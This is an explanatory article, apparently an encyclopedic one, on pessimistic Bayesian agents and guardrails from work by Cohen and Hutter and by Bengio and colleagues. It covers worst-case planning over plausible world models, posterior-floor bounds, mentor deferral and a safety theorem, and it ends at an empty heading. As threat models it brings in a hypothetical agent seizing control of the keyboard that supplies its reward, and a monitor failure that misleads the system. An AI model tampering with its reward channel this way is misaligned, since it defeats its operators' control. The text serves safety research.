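# Pessimistic Bayesian agents that act on worst-case plausible world models

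## Acting on the worst plausible world model

A pessimistic Bayesian agent is an artificial decision-maker that is uncertain how the world works and plans for the worst plausible case. It assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them as it makes observations. It sets aside the models that the evidence has made improbable and judges each action by the least favourable model that remains. This is meant to make the agent safer. A system that relies on its single best guess, or on an average of its guesses, can take an action that is disastrous under a model it had good reason to take seriously, and it may not discover the mistake until the disaster happens.

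There are two main designs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a complete agent that collects rewards, chooses its own actions and can defer to a mentor, meaning a trusted person or policy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea for a guardrail that rejects an action at run time when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Both papers consist mainly of theorems about idealized systems that can carry out Bayesian calculations exactly, which nobody knows how to do for a world of realistic complexity.

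### Hypotheses and their weights

A hypothesis here is a complete rule for prediction that gives a probability for each possible next observation, based on the history so far and, where there is an agent, the action it is about to take. For a diary that records only rain or dry, "tomorrow repeats today with probability 0.7" is a complete hypothesis, even though it predicts the weather poorly. Cohen and Hutter call a hypothesis a world-model, and Bengio and colleagues call it a theory. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* represents hypotheses as computer programs, which can represent any computable function.

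The model class is the set of hypotheses that the system gives a probability above zero before it sees any data. These starting probabilities are the prior weights, and they sum to one. A common choice of weights favours simpler hypotheses. Bengio suggests, as one option, a weight proportional to 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the length of the hypothesis when written in some fixed language. If L counts binary digits, each extra digit halves the weight.

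Data enter through the likelihood, which is the probability that a hypothesis gave to the observations that then occurred. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood and rescales the products so that they again sum to one:

posterior weight = (prior weight × likelihood) ÷ (sum of the same product over the whole model class)

Suppose two hypotheses start with weights of 0.5 each. If one assigns the first observation a probability of 0.8 and the other assigns it 0.2, their posterior weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A second observation with the same probabilities moves the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06. Updating depends only on how well the hypotheses predict relative to each other, so two hypotheses that have assigned the same probabilities to everything so far keep their starting ratio, however long the record grows.

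Cohen's informal post about the 2020 design, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, gives an example of such a pair. An advanced agent running on a computer in Oxford considers two accounts of where its rewards come from. In the first, reward depends on how satisfied the human operators are, and in the second, it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Both accounts fit the record as long as satisfied operators press the right keys. But they predict different rewards for a plan to seize control of the keyboard, which would earn high reward under the second account and low reward under the first because it would anger the operators. The agent has no experience of such a plan, so it cannot tell from its past observations which account to believe.

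A policy is a rule for choosing an action after any given history. Its expected reward under a hypothesis is the average of the future rewards it would bring, weighted by the probabilities of the possible futures under that hypothesis; later rewards usually count for less. This value can differ between hypotheses, so the agent needs a way to combine the values. A standard Bayesian agent averages them, weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability, and picks the policy with the highest average. A pessimistic agent finds each policy's lowest expected reward among the plausible hypotheses and picks the policy for which that lowest value is highest. A guardrail uses the probability of harm instead of expected reward, so the worst case is the highest probability among the plausible hypotheses.

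### The member whom the committee overrules

Bengio and colleagues explain the case for pessimism with a committee of wise members whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who it is. Each member states how probable it is that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging their answers amounts to a vote with equal weights, which works if the majority happens to side with the correct member but otherwise overrules that member.

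Using the highest figure that anyone on the committee states protects against this, even if we don't know which member is correct. The correct member's figure cannot exceed it, so neither can the true probability of harm. This requires only that the correct member be on the committee. Real hypotheses differ in credibility, and posterior weights account for this.

Suppose that four hypotheses remain after some data, and that a guardrail rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.1.

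| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm from the action | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Posterior average | | | 0.067 |

The average is 0.067, so the action passes, even though harm follows nine times in ten if D is true. The action would still pass if D predicted harm with certainty, because the average would rise only to 0.069. A hypothesis with weight 0.02 can add at most 0.02 to the average.

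If the posterior weights match the real odds of each hypothesis being true, the average is correct, and about 67 in a thousand actions would cause harm over a long run of situations like this one. But the weights depend on a prior that somebody chose, and a sufficiently grave harm would prevent that long run from happening. Whether a large enough penalty for harm would fix the averaging approach is disputed.

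### Why the worst case needs a cut

Over all four hypotheses the worst case is 0.90, so the guardrail rejects the action. Always taking the worst case over the entire model class makes the agent useless when the class is broad enough to be sure of containing the truth, though it may seem the simplest rule and is feasible with four hypotheses.

A construction in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, which they use for a different purpose, shows why an agent can't usefully take the worst case over a whole broad class of models. They alter the true hypothesis so that reward is zero forever from the moment a chosen event first happens. A broad class contains such an event-penalty model for every event that is not too hard to compute. If the event is "the agent takes this action at this moment", the matching model gives zero reward from then on, so the action's worst-case value over the whole class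 is zero. The same holds for every other action, including doing nothing, if that is an option. It holds even for familiar actions, because the event specifies the current moment, which has not occurred before. All the options therefore tie at zero, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. A guardrail that used the whole class would have to reject every action, because for each one the class contains a hypothesis that fits the past and predicts harm the instant the action is taken.

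More data will not remove these hypotheses. An event-penalty model assigns the past exactly the same probabilities as the true hypothesis, so the ratio between their weights stays at its prior value until the event occurs. The prior itself keeps most of their weights low. A description of the true world plus a special exception is normally longer than a description of the true world alone, and under a simplicity prior, an exception that takes ten more bits to write reduces the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

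The agent therefore considers only plausible hypotheses. It ranks the models in its class by posterior weight, keeps the top-ranked ones as the plausible set, and takes the worst case among them. This mostly excludes elaborate invented disasters, but it may not exclude simple ones. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that some simple theories, consistent with even an arbitrarily large dataset, might predict harm from harmless actions.

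It remains to decide where to cut, and the example shows how much hangs on that.

| Plausible set | Posterior weight covered | Worst-case probability of harm | Result at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | allow |
| A, B | 0.90 | 0.05 | allow |
| A, B, C | 0.98 | 0.40 | reject |
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.90 | reject |

If D is true, only the full set gives an actual upper bound. The set of A, B and C also leads the agent to reject the action, but by luck, since its figure of 0.40 is less than half the true probability and a threshold of 0.5 would have let the action through. If A is true, both larger sets lead the agent to reject an action that goes wrong once in a hundred times. The agent cannot tell which hypothesis is true, so it can only set the cutoff low enough that the set very probably includes the true one, and accept the refusals that the extra hypotheses cause.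 Cohen and Hutter add hypotheses from the highest-ranked down until they cover a fixed share of the posterior weight, while Bengio and colleagues compare the weight of each hypothesis with the weight of those ranked above it.

### Worst-case choice before 2020

Maximin choice, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, is much older than these designs. In a 1950 book, the statistician Abraham Wald called the equivalent rule for losses reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution or does not know it, and so cannot assign probabilities.

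Economists arrived at a similar rule from observed behaviour. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they name. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the known urn for black implies that black has a chance below one half in the other urn, and preferring it for red implies the same about red, yet the two chances must add up to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proposed in their working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that people in this position hold a set of priors and value each bet at its lowest expected utility over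 the set. If utility is counted in dollars, someone who thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls would value a bet on either colour at $30 for that urn and $50 for the known one.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) established which preferences fit this pattern. Anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if maximizing the lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. Except in a trivial case, the choices determine that set uniquely. One of the axioms is uncertainty aversion: if two bets are equally attractive, a mixture of them is at least as attractive as either, because the mixture hedges. The theorem does not show how to derive the set of distributions from data, as Iyengar (2002) pointed out in *Robust dynamic programming*.

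Iyengar gave such a method in a 2005 journal article. He worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. Planners usually estimate those chances from historical records and then treat the estimates as exact. Iyengar instead gave every state and action a set of possible transition probabilities, built from the statistical confidence region around the estimate, and defined a policy's value as its minimum expected reward over all of them. His method requires one structural assumption, called rectangularity, which means that the choice of worst-case probabilities for one state doesn't restrict the choice for any other. The value can then be calculated step by step, as in the ordinary case, with only modestly more computation.

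In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) obtained closely related results for finite numbers of states and actions. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time than the usual optimal strategy, even with only a crude guess at how uncertain the probabilities were. So worst-case planning over a limited set of models can be useful and require little computation, at least where the set comes from good records.

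Assuming the worst case without such a limit worked less well. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a learning method that maximizes the worst possible return, but Chris Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good.

Cohen and Hutter object that the robust methods require too much knowledge. Those methods need approximately correct transition probabilities for every state, which means somebody must have explored every state, including the failures that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. This is tolerable for flight routes, where bad weather is on record, but it doesn't help against a kind of failure that has never happened. Their agent therefore doesn't use a list of states. Its hypotheses may depend on the entire history, the rules of the environment may change over time, and the only assumption about the environment's form is that the true hypothesis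 belongs to a countable model class, meaning one whose hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent also takes the worst case over whole hypotheses, each an account of how everything works, whereas Iyengar's adversary can combine the worst transition from each state into one world. An event that has never occurred can still count against an action if some plausible hypothesis attaches a penalty to it.

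Cohen and Hutter based the structure of their agent on an optimistic agent that Peter Sunehag and Hutter published in 2015, which acts on the most favorable of its hypotheses to encourage exploration. Their agent takes the minimum over hypotheses instead of the maximum, which discourages novelty. Because it makes so few assumptions, there is no guarantee in the general setting that its posterior can be calculated in a feasible time.

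### What the guarantees need

The committee argument fails if no member has the correct theory, because the highest estimate is then not guaranteed to bound the true figure. The model class must therefore include the true hypothesis with a prior weight above zero. That hypothesis must also keep enough posterior weight to stay above the cutoff for plausible models, even through a misleading run of observations.

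A practical system also has to search for plausible hypotheses, because its model class is too large to check one hypothesis at a time. Bengio thinks the serious danger is that the search misses a plausible hypothesis, because the system may then be confidently wrong about harm. Wrongly including an implausible hypothesis only makes the system somewhat more cautious than necessary.

However, repeated needless caution can make an agent much less useful. A guardrail that rejects every action satisfies any limit on harm, so a safety guarantee alone does not make a system worth running. Cohen concedes in his post that it is unclear how useful his agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it is safe.

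## How much posterior weight the true hypothesis can lose

Misleading data can lower the true hypothesis's posterior weight. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries, and a system that observes this will shift weight towards the hypothesis that the coin is biased. If the true hypothesis loses enough weight, it drops out of the plausible set. Cohen and Hutter rely on a theorem that limits how far the weight can fall, as do Bengio and colleagues. The theorem requires the true hypothesis to have a prior weight above zero, but it assumes almost nothing about how the data are generated.

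### A share with no expected profit

The proof uses the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, so a weight of 0.1 becomes 10 and a weight of 0.005 becomes 200. The first step is to show that this inverse does not rise on average from one observation to the next if the true hypothesis generates the observations.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the system gives that hypothesis a prior weight of 0.1 and puts the other 0.9 on the hypothesis that it lands heads with probability 0.8.

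| First toss | True probability | Posterior weight of the fair coin | Inverse of that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.065 | 15.4 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.217 | 4.6 |
| Average | | 0.141 | 10.0 |

The average inverse is exactly where it started. The weight itself rises on average, from 0.1 to 0.141.

The same thing happens with any other numbers, because Bayes' rule changes the inverse as follows:

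new inverse = old inverse × (posterior average's probability for the observation ÷ true hypothesis's probability for it)

The expected new inverse is the sum, over all possible observations, of the chance of each observation times the new inverse that follows it. The true hypothesis generates the data, so the chance of each observation is the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The new inverse has this same probability as a divisor, so the two cancel. This leaves the old inverse times the sum of the posterior average's probabilities over all observations that can occur. That sum is at most one, so the expected new inverse is at most the old one.

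A process is a martingale if it stays level in expectation and a supermartingale if it never rises in expectation. Cohen and Hutter state that the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight is a martingale, which is correct when the true hypothesis gives some probability to every observation that its rivals give probability to. Bengio and colleagues allow for rivals that also put probability on observations that cannot occur. The inverse then falls on average, which favors the true hypothesis. The result holds under any policy, because every hypothesis is conditioned on the agent's action.

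Bengio and colleagues explain the second step by treating the inverse as the price of a share. With a prior weight of 0.1, the share costs 10. Suppose you buy one and plan to sell if the price ever reaches 200. If the chance of that were above 5%, the plan would bring in more than 10 on average, and you would have an expected profit from a share whose price does not rise in expectation. So the chance is at most 5%. A price of 200 corresponds to a posterior weight of 0.005, which means that a true hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.005. For any failure probability δ, the general statement is:

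with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ × its prior weight

This level is the posterior floor. It follows from the share price by Ville's inequality, which applies to any supermartingale that cannot go negative. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) traces the use of such processes to Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis on the wealth of gamblers. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes the inequality as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. Markov's inequality would give the same 5% only for one moment fixed in advance, such as the thousandth observation, while Ville's 5% covers the whole run, however long it is. An agent or guardrail needs the stronger guarantee because it has to be right at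 every step, and the risks at separate steps could add up.

The floor holds whether or not the prior is good. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove essentially the same theorem for ordinary statistics and stress that its probabilities concern the data and do not require anyone to believe the prior. In one of their examples, a statistician draws balls without replacement from an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls. After each draw, the statistician keeps every possible count of green balls whose posterior weight is more than a twentieth of its prior weight. The true count stays in this set throughout the sampling with probability at least 95%. In their example, 61 draws are enough to conclude that green balls outnumber red ones. A very inaccurate prior makes the sets wider, but the 95% guarantee still holds.

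### One unlucky observation

Bengio and colleagues use two hypotheses about a string of zeros and ones to show that no general proof can put the floor much higher. The true hypothesis says the first symbol is 1 with probability δ, while the rival says it is certain to be 1. From the second symbol onwards, both predict fair coin tosses.

Let δ be 0.05 and the prior weight of the true hypothesis 0.1. In 95% of cases the first symbol is 0, which refutes the rival, and the weight of the true hypothesis jumps to 1. In the other 5% the first symbol is 1, and the weight becomes

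(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0055

which is only just above the floor of 0.005. It then stays at 0.0055 for ever, because the two hypotheses agree about every later symbol and no further evidence can separate them. With a smaller prior the weight lands even closer to the floor. A prior of 0.01 gives about 0.000505, against a floor of 0.0005.

The example is contrived, and in most runs of most problems the true hypothesis will lose much less weight. However, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice, so designers should not count on the bound being very loose.

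### Evidence that repeats

A loss like this cannot last when the observations are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.), like repeated tosses of one coin. A hypothesis that gets the distribution wrong is wrong about every draw, so later draws eventually outweigh an unlucky start.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis converges to one with probability one if it has a positive prior, the model class is countable, and no two hypotheses in the class are the same distribution. The true hypothesis eventually has the highest weight and keeps it, though the theorem gives no estimate of when this happens. The proof uses a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949, which can fail only on a set of hypotheses with a total prior weight of zero. A hypothesis with a positive prior cannot belong to such a set. In an uncountable class,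 each hypothesis can have a prior weight of zero, so this argument does not apply.

How fast the true hypothesis wins depends on how different its rival is. The logarithm of the odds in its favour grows on average, with each observation, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the expected value, when the true hypothesis generates the data, of the logarithm of its probability for an observation divided by the rival's probability for it. For a fair coin and a rival hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.6, it is

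0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.0204

in natural-log units, or nats. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against the fair coin amount to 6.9 nats, so it takes about 340 tosses to bring the two hypotheses level on average. Chance matters a good deal along the way. The standard deviation after 340 tosses is about 3.7 nats, so the odds could easily still be 40 to 1 in either direction. If the rival gives heads a probability of 0.51, the divergence is about a hundred times smaller, and drawing level takes roughly 34,500 tosses.

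The rate depends on the true hypothesis, so nobody can calculate it without already knowing which hypothesis is true. For that reason, *SLICE* (2026), a paper on sequential statistical inference, uses the expected growth of this kind of ratio only as a benchmark.

The steady growth is consistent with the first step of the proof, where nothing improved on average. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) contains a short proof that the odds of a rival against the true hypothesis form a martingale, so in the example their average stays at 1,000 to 1 for as long as the tossing continues. In a typical run the odds shrink towards zero, but in rare runs with far too many heads they become enormous, which keeps the average unchanged. The posterior floor limits how often such runs occur.

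### Rivals that never lose ground

If a rival makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis about everything the system observes, the KL divergence is zero and the rival's odds relative to the true hypothesis never change. Two different hypotheses about a coin can't match in this way, but such rivals are common for an agent because it observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. They include the event-penalty models and the two accounts of reward in Cohen's keyboard example.

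Cohen and Hutter use a lemma from earlier work by Hutter. It states that, with probability one, either a rival's posterior weight goes to zero or its predictions about the whole future converge to those of the true hypothesis. For their agent, this convergence covers the future under the policy that the agent actually follows. A rival can therefore keep a large weight for ever and predict everything that happens, but still be badly wrong about an action outside that policy.

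Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which such a rival can even gain weight. One hypothesis predicts a signal whenever harm has occurred, and another predicts it whenever the monitoring equipment records harm. The two make the same predictions while the equipment works. If the equipment fails, the signal follows the recording, and the hypothesis about actual harm loses weight, perhaps a lot of it. The posterior floor does not prevent this loss, because the floor applies to whichever hypothesis generates the data, which is now the one about recordings.

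### Setting the cut-off

The cut-off must be below the posterior floor for the true hypothesis to stay in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ. In the harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues, the plausibility threshold α must therefore be smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, a similar limit applies to 1 − β, the share of posterior weight that the plausible set may leave out. Their safety theorem normally requires an even smaller share.

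But nobody knows this prior weight, because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Under a simplicity prior, a true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down (only about twelve characters of text) has a prior weight of about 2<sup>−100</sup>, or 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. With δ at 0.01, the cut-off has to be below about 8 × 10<sup>−33</sup>, which means a pessimism level β with 32 nines after the decimal point. For a hypothesis of a thousand characters, the cut-off would be around 10<sup>−2410</sup>.

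Slightly underestimating the length of the true hypothesis can void the guarantee. The probability that the true hypothesis ever leaves the plausible set is at most α divided by its prior weight. Suppose designers assume the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe and choose α to make this bound 0.01. If it actually takes 107 bits, its prior weight is 128 times smaller and the bound rises to 1.28, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

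Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) face the same problem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where a system imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but they concede that the programmers probably won't know this weight and offer no general guidance on estimating it. They add that program length depends on the programming language, and that there are no clear criteria for choosing one.

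Their toy example shows that a very low cut-off can work. It has 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator and an α of 10<sup>−14</sup>. If the prior weights are equal, the probability that the true model leaves the plausible set is at most about 5 in a billion. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the system asked for help an average of about 487 times per run. But the designers could count the models in this example, and ordinary experience could test each model's predictions.

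The rule that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use for their urn compares the posterior weight of each hypothesis with its own prior weight, so an agent can apply it without knowing the prior weight of the true hypothesis. But whenever this rule keeps the true hypothesis, it also keeps every event-penalty model whose event has not yet happened, however elaborate, because their weights change in the same proportion. A cut-off on the posterior weight itself can exclude the elaborate models.

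Even so, a cut-off of 8 × 10<sup>−33</sup> excludes few of them. After the true hypothesis has gained most of the posterior weight, an event-penalty model is still above the cut-off if its exception takes fewer than about 106 extra bits to describe. A cut-off low enough to protect the true hypothesis at the start is therefore much lower than necessary later, which makes the agent too cautious.

Training before deployment could help with this. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first actions and then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. Cohen and colleagues suggest the same for their imitator and explain when it works. If half of the remaining models confidently predict one action and half another, a single step nearly doubles the true model's weight. At that rate, a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup> would reach 0.1 after about 97 steps. With δ at 0.01, the cut-off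 could then be just under 0.001, and only event-penalty models with exceptions of about ten bits or fewer would remain. The weight grows much more slowly if each of the other models departs from the true one at a different step, because each step then eliminates only one of them.

Training also can't eliminate rivals that make the same predictions as the true hypothesis throughout. If these rivals together start with nine times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, its posterior weight can't exceed 0.1 until they differ from it in the probability they assign to some observation.

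## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter rely on event-penalty models for safety, although so far these models have been a nuisance that makes an agent more cautious than necessary. Their agent avoids a disaster because one of its plausible models predicts that the disaster would end all reward, and no observation can refute that model before the disaster happens. The designers don't have to describe the disaster or even think of it. This matters because nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment. If somebody could, programming the agent to avoid them would be enough.

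### The plan with the best worst case

At each step, the agent ranks the hypotheses in its model class by posterior weight and adds them to the plausible set, starting with the highest, until the set covers more than β of the total weight. In the earlier guardrail example, hypotheses A, B, C and D had weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. A pessimism level of β = 0.95 keeps A, B and C, which together cover 0.98. Raising β to 0.98 adds D, because the set must then cover more than 0.98.

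The plausible set is always finite, even if the model class is infinite, because the weights sum to one and β is below one. It also includes every hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least 1 − β, because the weights of all the others sum to at most β. The safety proof depends on this property.

The agent then compares policies by their expected reward, which has a precise form called the value:

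value = (1 − γ) × expected value of (next reward + γ × the one after + γ² × the one after that + …)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below one. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the value in the same range. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest value across the world models in the plausible set, and the agent chooses the policy that maximizes this pessimistic value.

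Suppose the action in the guardrail example is part of a bold plan, which has a value of 0.9 if it causes no harm and 0 if it does. A familiar plan has a value of 0.5 under all four hypotheses.

| Pessimism level β | Plausible set | Pessimistic value of the bold plan | Pessimistic value of the familiar plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | 0.89 | 0.50 | bold |
| 0.95 | A, B, C | 0.54 | 0.50 | bold |
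| 0.98 | A, B, C, D | 0.09 | 0.50 | familiar |

An agent that averaged over the hypotheses would value the bold plan at 0.84 and choose it. The pessimistic agent switches to the familiar plan once β is high enough for the plausible set to include D, under which the bold plan causes harm nine times in ten. It repeats the calculation at every step, so it can abandon a plan halfway if new data change the plausible set.

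Nobody could carry out this calculation for a rich model class. The paper's appendix gives an algorithm that examines every possible continuation of the history up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10<sup>414</sup> continuations of that length. Because the algorithm takes a new minimum at each step of the plan, the worst hypothesis can change partway through, which can make the algorithm more cautious than the definition requires.

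In his informal post on Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen imagines a version that needs less computation. An adversary would search for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts the agent's plan would turn out badly. He concedes that people may never find an approximation that keeps the safety results.

### When the mentor acts instead

Pessimism discourages exploration, so an agent that only followed the rule above might never learn that a better policy exists. The agent therefore has a mentor, whose policy it cannot compute and can only learn about by letting the mentor choose an action and observing the choice.

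The agent keeps a second set of weights, over models of the mentor, to predict what the mentor would do. Each model gives the probability of every action the mentor might take after any history. The agent updates these weights only on steps where the mentor acts.

At each step the agent randomly draws one world model and one mentor model according to their posterior weights, and calculates the value this mentor would achieve in this world. Drawing from the posterior this way is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The agent then adds positive random noise to its own pessimistic value and defers to the mentor if the sampled mentor's value is still higher.

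Cohen and Hutter use the example of noise spread evenly between 0 and 2. If the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the sampled mentor's value is 0.7, the agent defers when the noise is below 0.2, a 10% chance. Because the noise is always above zero, the agent doesn't defer if the sampled value is 0.5 or less, and the chance of deferring vanishes once the mentor has nothing extra to offer. The agent will defer repeatedly if the mentor's advantage lasts, because the noise can be arbitrarily small.

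This rule includes no test for danger or novelty. Rohin Shah, who summarized the design for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the key insight was that deferral in new situations follows from assuming the worst about reward there. The plausible models disagree more in a new situation, which lowers the pessimistic value. The sampled mentor's value does not have to fall with it, so the gap between the two tends to widen.

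The agent always defers in one case, when every policy has a pessimistic value of zero, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition. Each policy then earns nothing under some plausible model, so the agent has no grounds for preferring any of them.

The results rest on three main assumptions. First, the true hypothesis must belong to the model class, which must be countable. Cohen and Hutter consider this innocuous if the class contains every semicomputable model (roughly, every model whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below). Second, the mentor's policy must belong to the countable class of mentor models. Third, the rewards the agent actually receives must never fall below some fixed positive amount. The agent still thinks zero reward is possible but never receives it, which ensures that the zero condition arises only finitely often. Cohen points out that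 if the operators failed to keep rewards above zero, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

No assumption requires the mentor to be skilled or careful. The agent's performance and safety are both relative to whatever the mentor does.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter begin their performance results with a lemma they call the merging of top opinions. With probability one, the predictions of every hypothesis in the plausible set converge to those of the true hypothesis, in the sense that the largest gap between the probabilities the two assign to any future event, however distant, goes to zero.

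Most of this follows from the earlier result that each rival hypothesis either loses its weight or converges to the truth. But that result alone would allow the plausible set to keep changing forever, with each new member wrong in a new way. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of all the posterior weights sum to one, so no share of the weight keeps moving to new hypotheses. After some point, then, the plausible set contains only hypotheses from a fixed finite list, all of which converge to the truth.

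For the agent, the lemma concerns only the policy it follows. Two theorems extend the result to the mentor. With probability one, the pessimistic policy's value is in the limit at least as high as that of the mentor's policy, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent may still keep asking forever. If the chance of a request at step t were 1/t, for example, it would go to zero, but the expected number of requests would grow without limit.

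The proof supposes that the mentor's policy keeps looking better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The agent then keeps deferring with a probability that stays above some positive level. It therefore sees enough of the mentor's behaviour to predict accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor for one step, then two, and eventually any fixed number. If the mentor's advantage arose within those steps, all the plausible models would come to agree about it, and the agent would adopt the behaviour because it always picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The advantage must therefore come from rewards beyond the steps the agent has learned to predict, however many those are. But discounting limits how much distant rewards can matter. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything more than 350 steps ahead contributes less than 0.03 to the value. Rewards far enough ahead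 are therefore too small to produce the fixed margin, so the supposition is false.

These results are asymptotic, so they describe what happens eventually but don't limit how long it takes. The agent could do worse than its mentor for a million steps without contradicting them.

### Traps

A stronger kind of result would limit the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy available from the start. No agent can have a useful regret bound in every environment, because some environments contain traps. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and cannot go back. In one environment, the left door leads to high reward forever and the right door to almost none. In a second environment the doors are swapped, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which environment it is in. Whatever its policy, in at least one of these environments it has at least a one-half chance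 of choosing the wrong door, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

Such bounds are possible under narrower assumptions if the agent has outside help. Cohen and Hutter cite Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 proof of a regret bound for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite set of Markov models that includes the true one.

Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem avoids the problem by comparing policies from the agent's present position. Once the agent is behind the wrong door, the mentor could do no better from there, so the agent counts as matching its mentor. Protection against traps must therefore come from the safety theorem. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also compares policies from the agent's present position, for a successor design, and proves how fast that design's shortfall shrinks.

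It is dangerous for an advanced agent to aim for more than matching a mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that eventually perform optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because some untried course of action might be the best one. They prove that, with probability one, it ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. They compare incapacitation to a mental hospital taking away a patient's pens. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment earns nearly the maximum reward forever. An agent that leaves exploration to a mentor gives up the guarantee of optimality and avoids this result.

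### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns events, which are sets of histories that end with an action. An event happens when the history so far, together with the action just chosen, belongs to the set. For example, "the agent presses the red button" and "the agent sends its thousandth email" are both events.

Cohen and Hutter prove a limit on what the agent does for any event E that a computer can recognize with little enough computation. As β approaches one, the probability approaches one that the agent never causes E for the first time, so that if E has not happened before, it happens only if the mentor takes the action that causes it. They call this the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, where the precedent is that E has never happened.

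The proof uses the event-penalty model for E, written μ<sub>E</sub>. It matches the true hypothesis μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. A program can run this model by running μ and checking at each step whether E has happened. If the check takes little enough computation, μ<sub>E</sub> is in the model class and has a prior weight above zero. Let c<sub>E</sub> be the ratio of its prior weight to that of μ.

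The posterior weight of μ<sub>E</sub> remains exactly c<sub>E</sub> times that of μ until E happens, because data cannot change this ratio before then. If the posterior weight of μ<sub>E</sub> is greater than 1 − β, μ<sub>E</sub> must be in the plausible set.

Consider a policy whose next action would make E happen. The policy earns nothing from then on under μ<sub>E</sub>, so its pessimistic value is zero. If some other policy has a pessimistic value above zero, the agent prefers that one. If no policy does, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses the action. The agent does not cause E in either case.

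So the agent can cause E only if the weight of μ<sub>E</sub> falls to 1 − β or lower, which happens only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − β) ÷ c<sub>E</sub> or lower. The posterior floor limits the chance that this ever happens over the agent's whole lifetime:

probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) ÷ (c<sub>E</sub> × w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

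The argument holds whether or not E is actually harmful. The agent avoids E because one of its models attaches a penalty to it, and that model is false whenever E is harmless. The protection extends to unforeseen disasters because the agent treats every sufficiently simple new event as a possible disaster.

With the same probability, the agent also has no incentive to cause E as a step towards more reward, because its pessimistic value after E is zero whatever it does next. This removes a reason for the agent to work towards E over many steps.

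### How high β has to be

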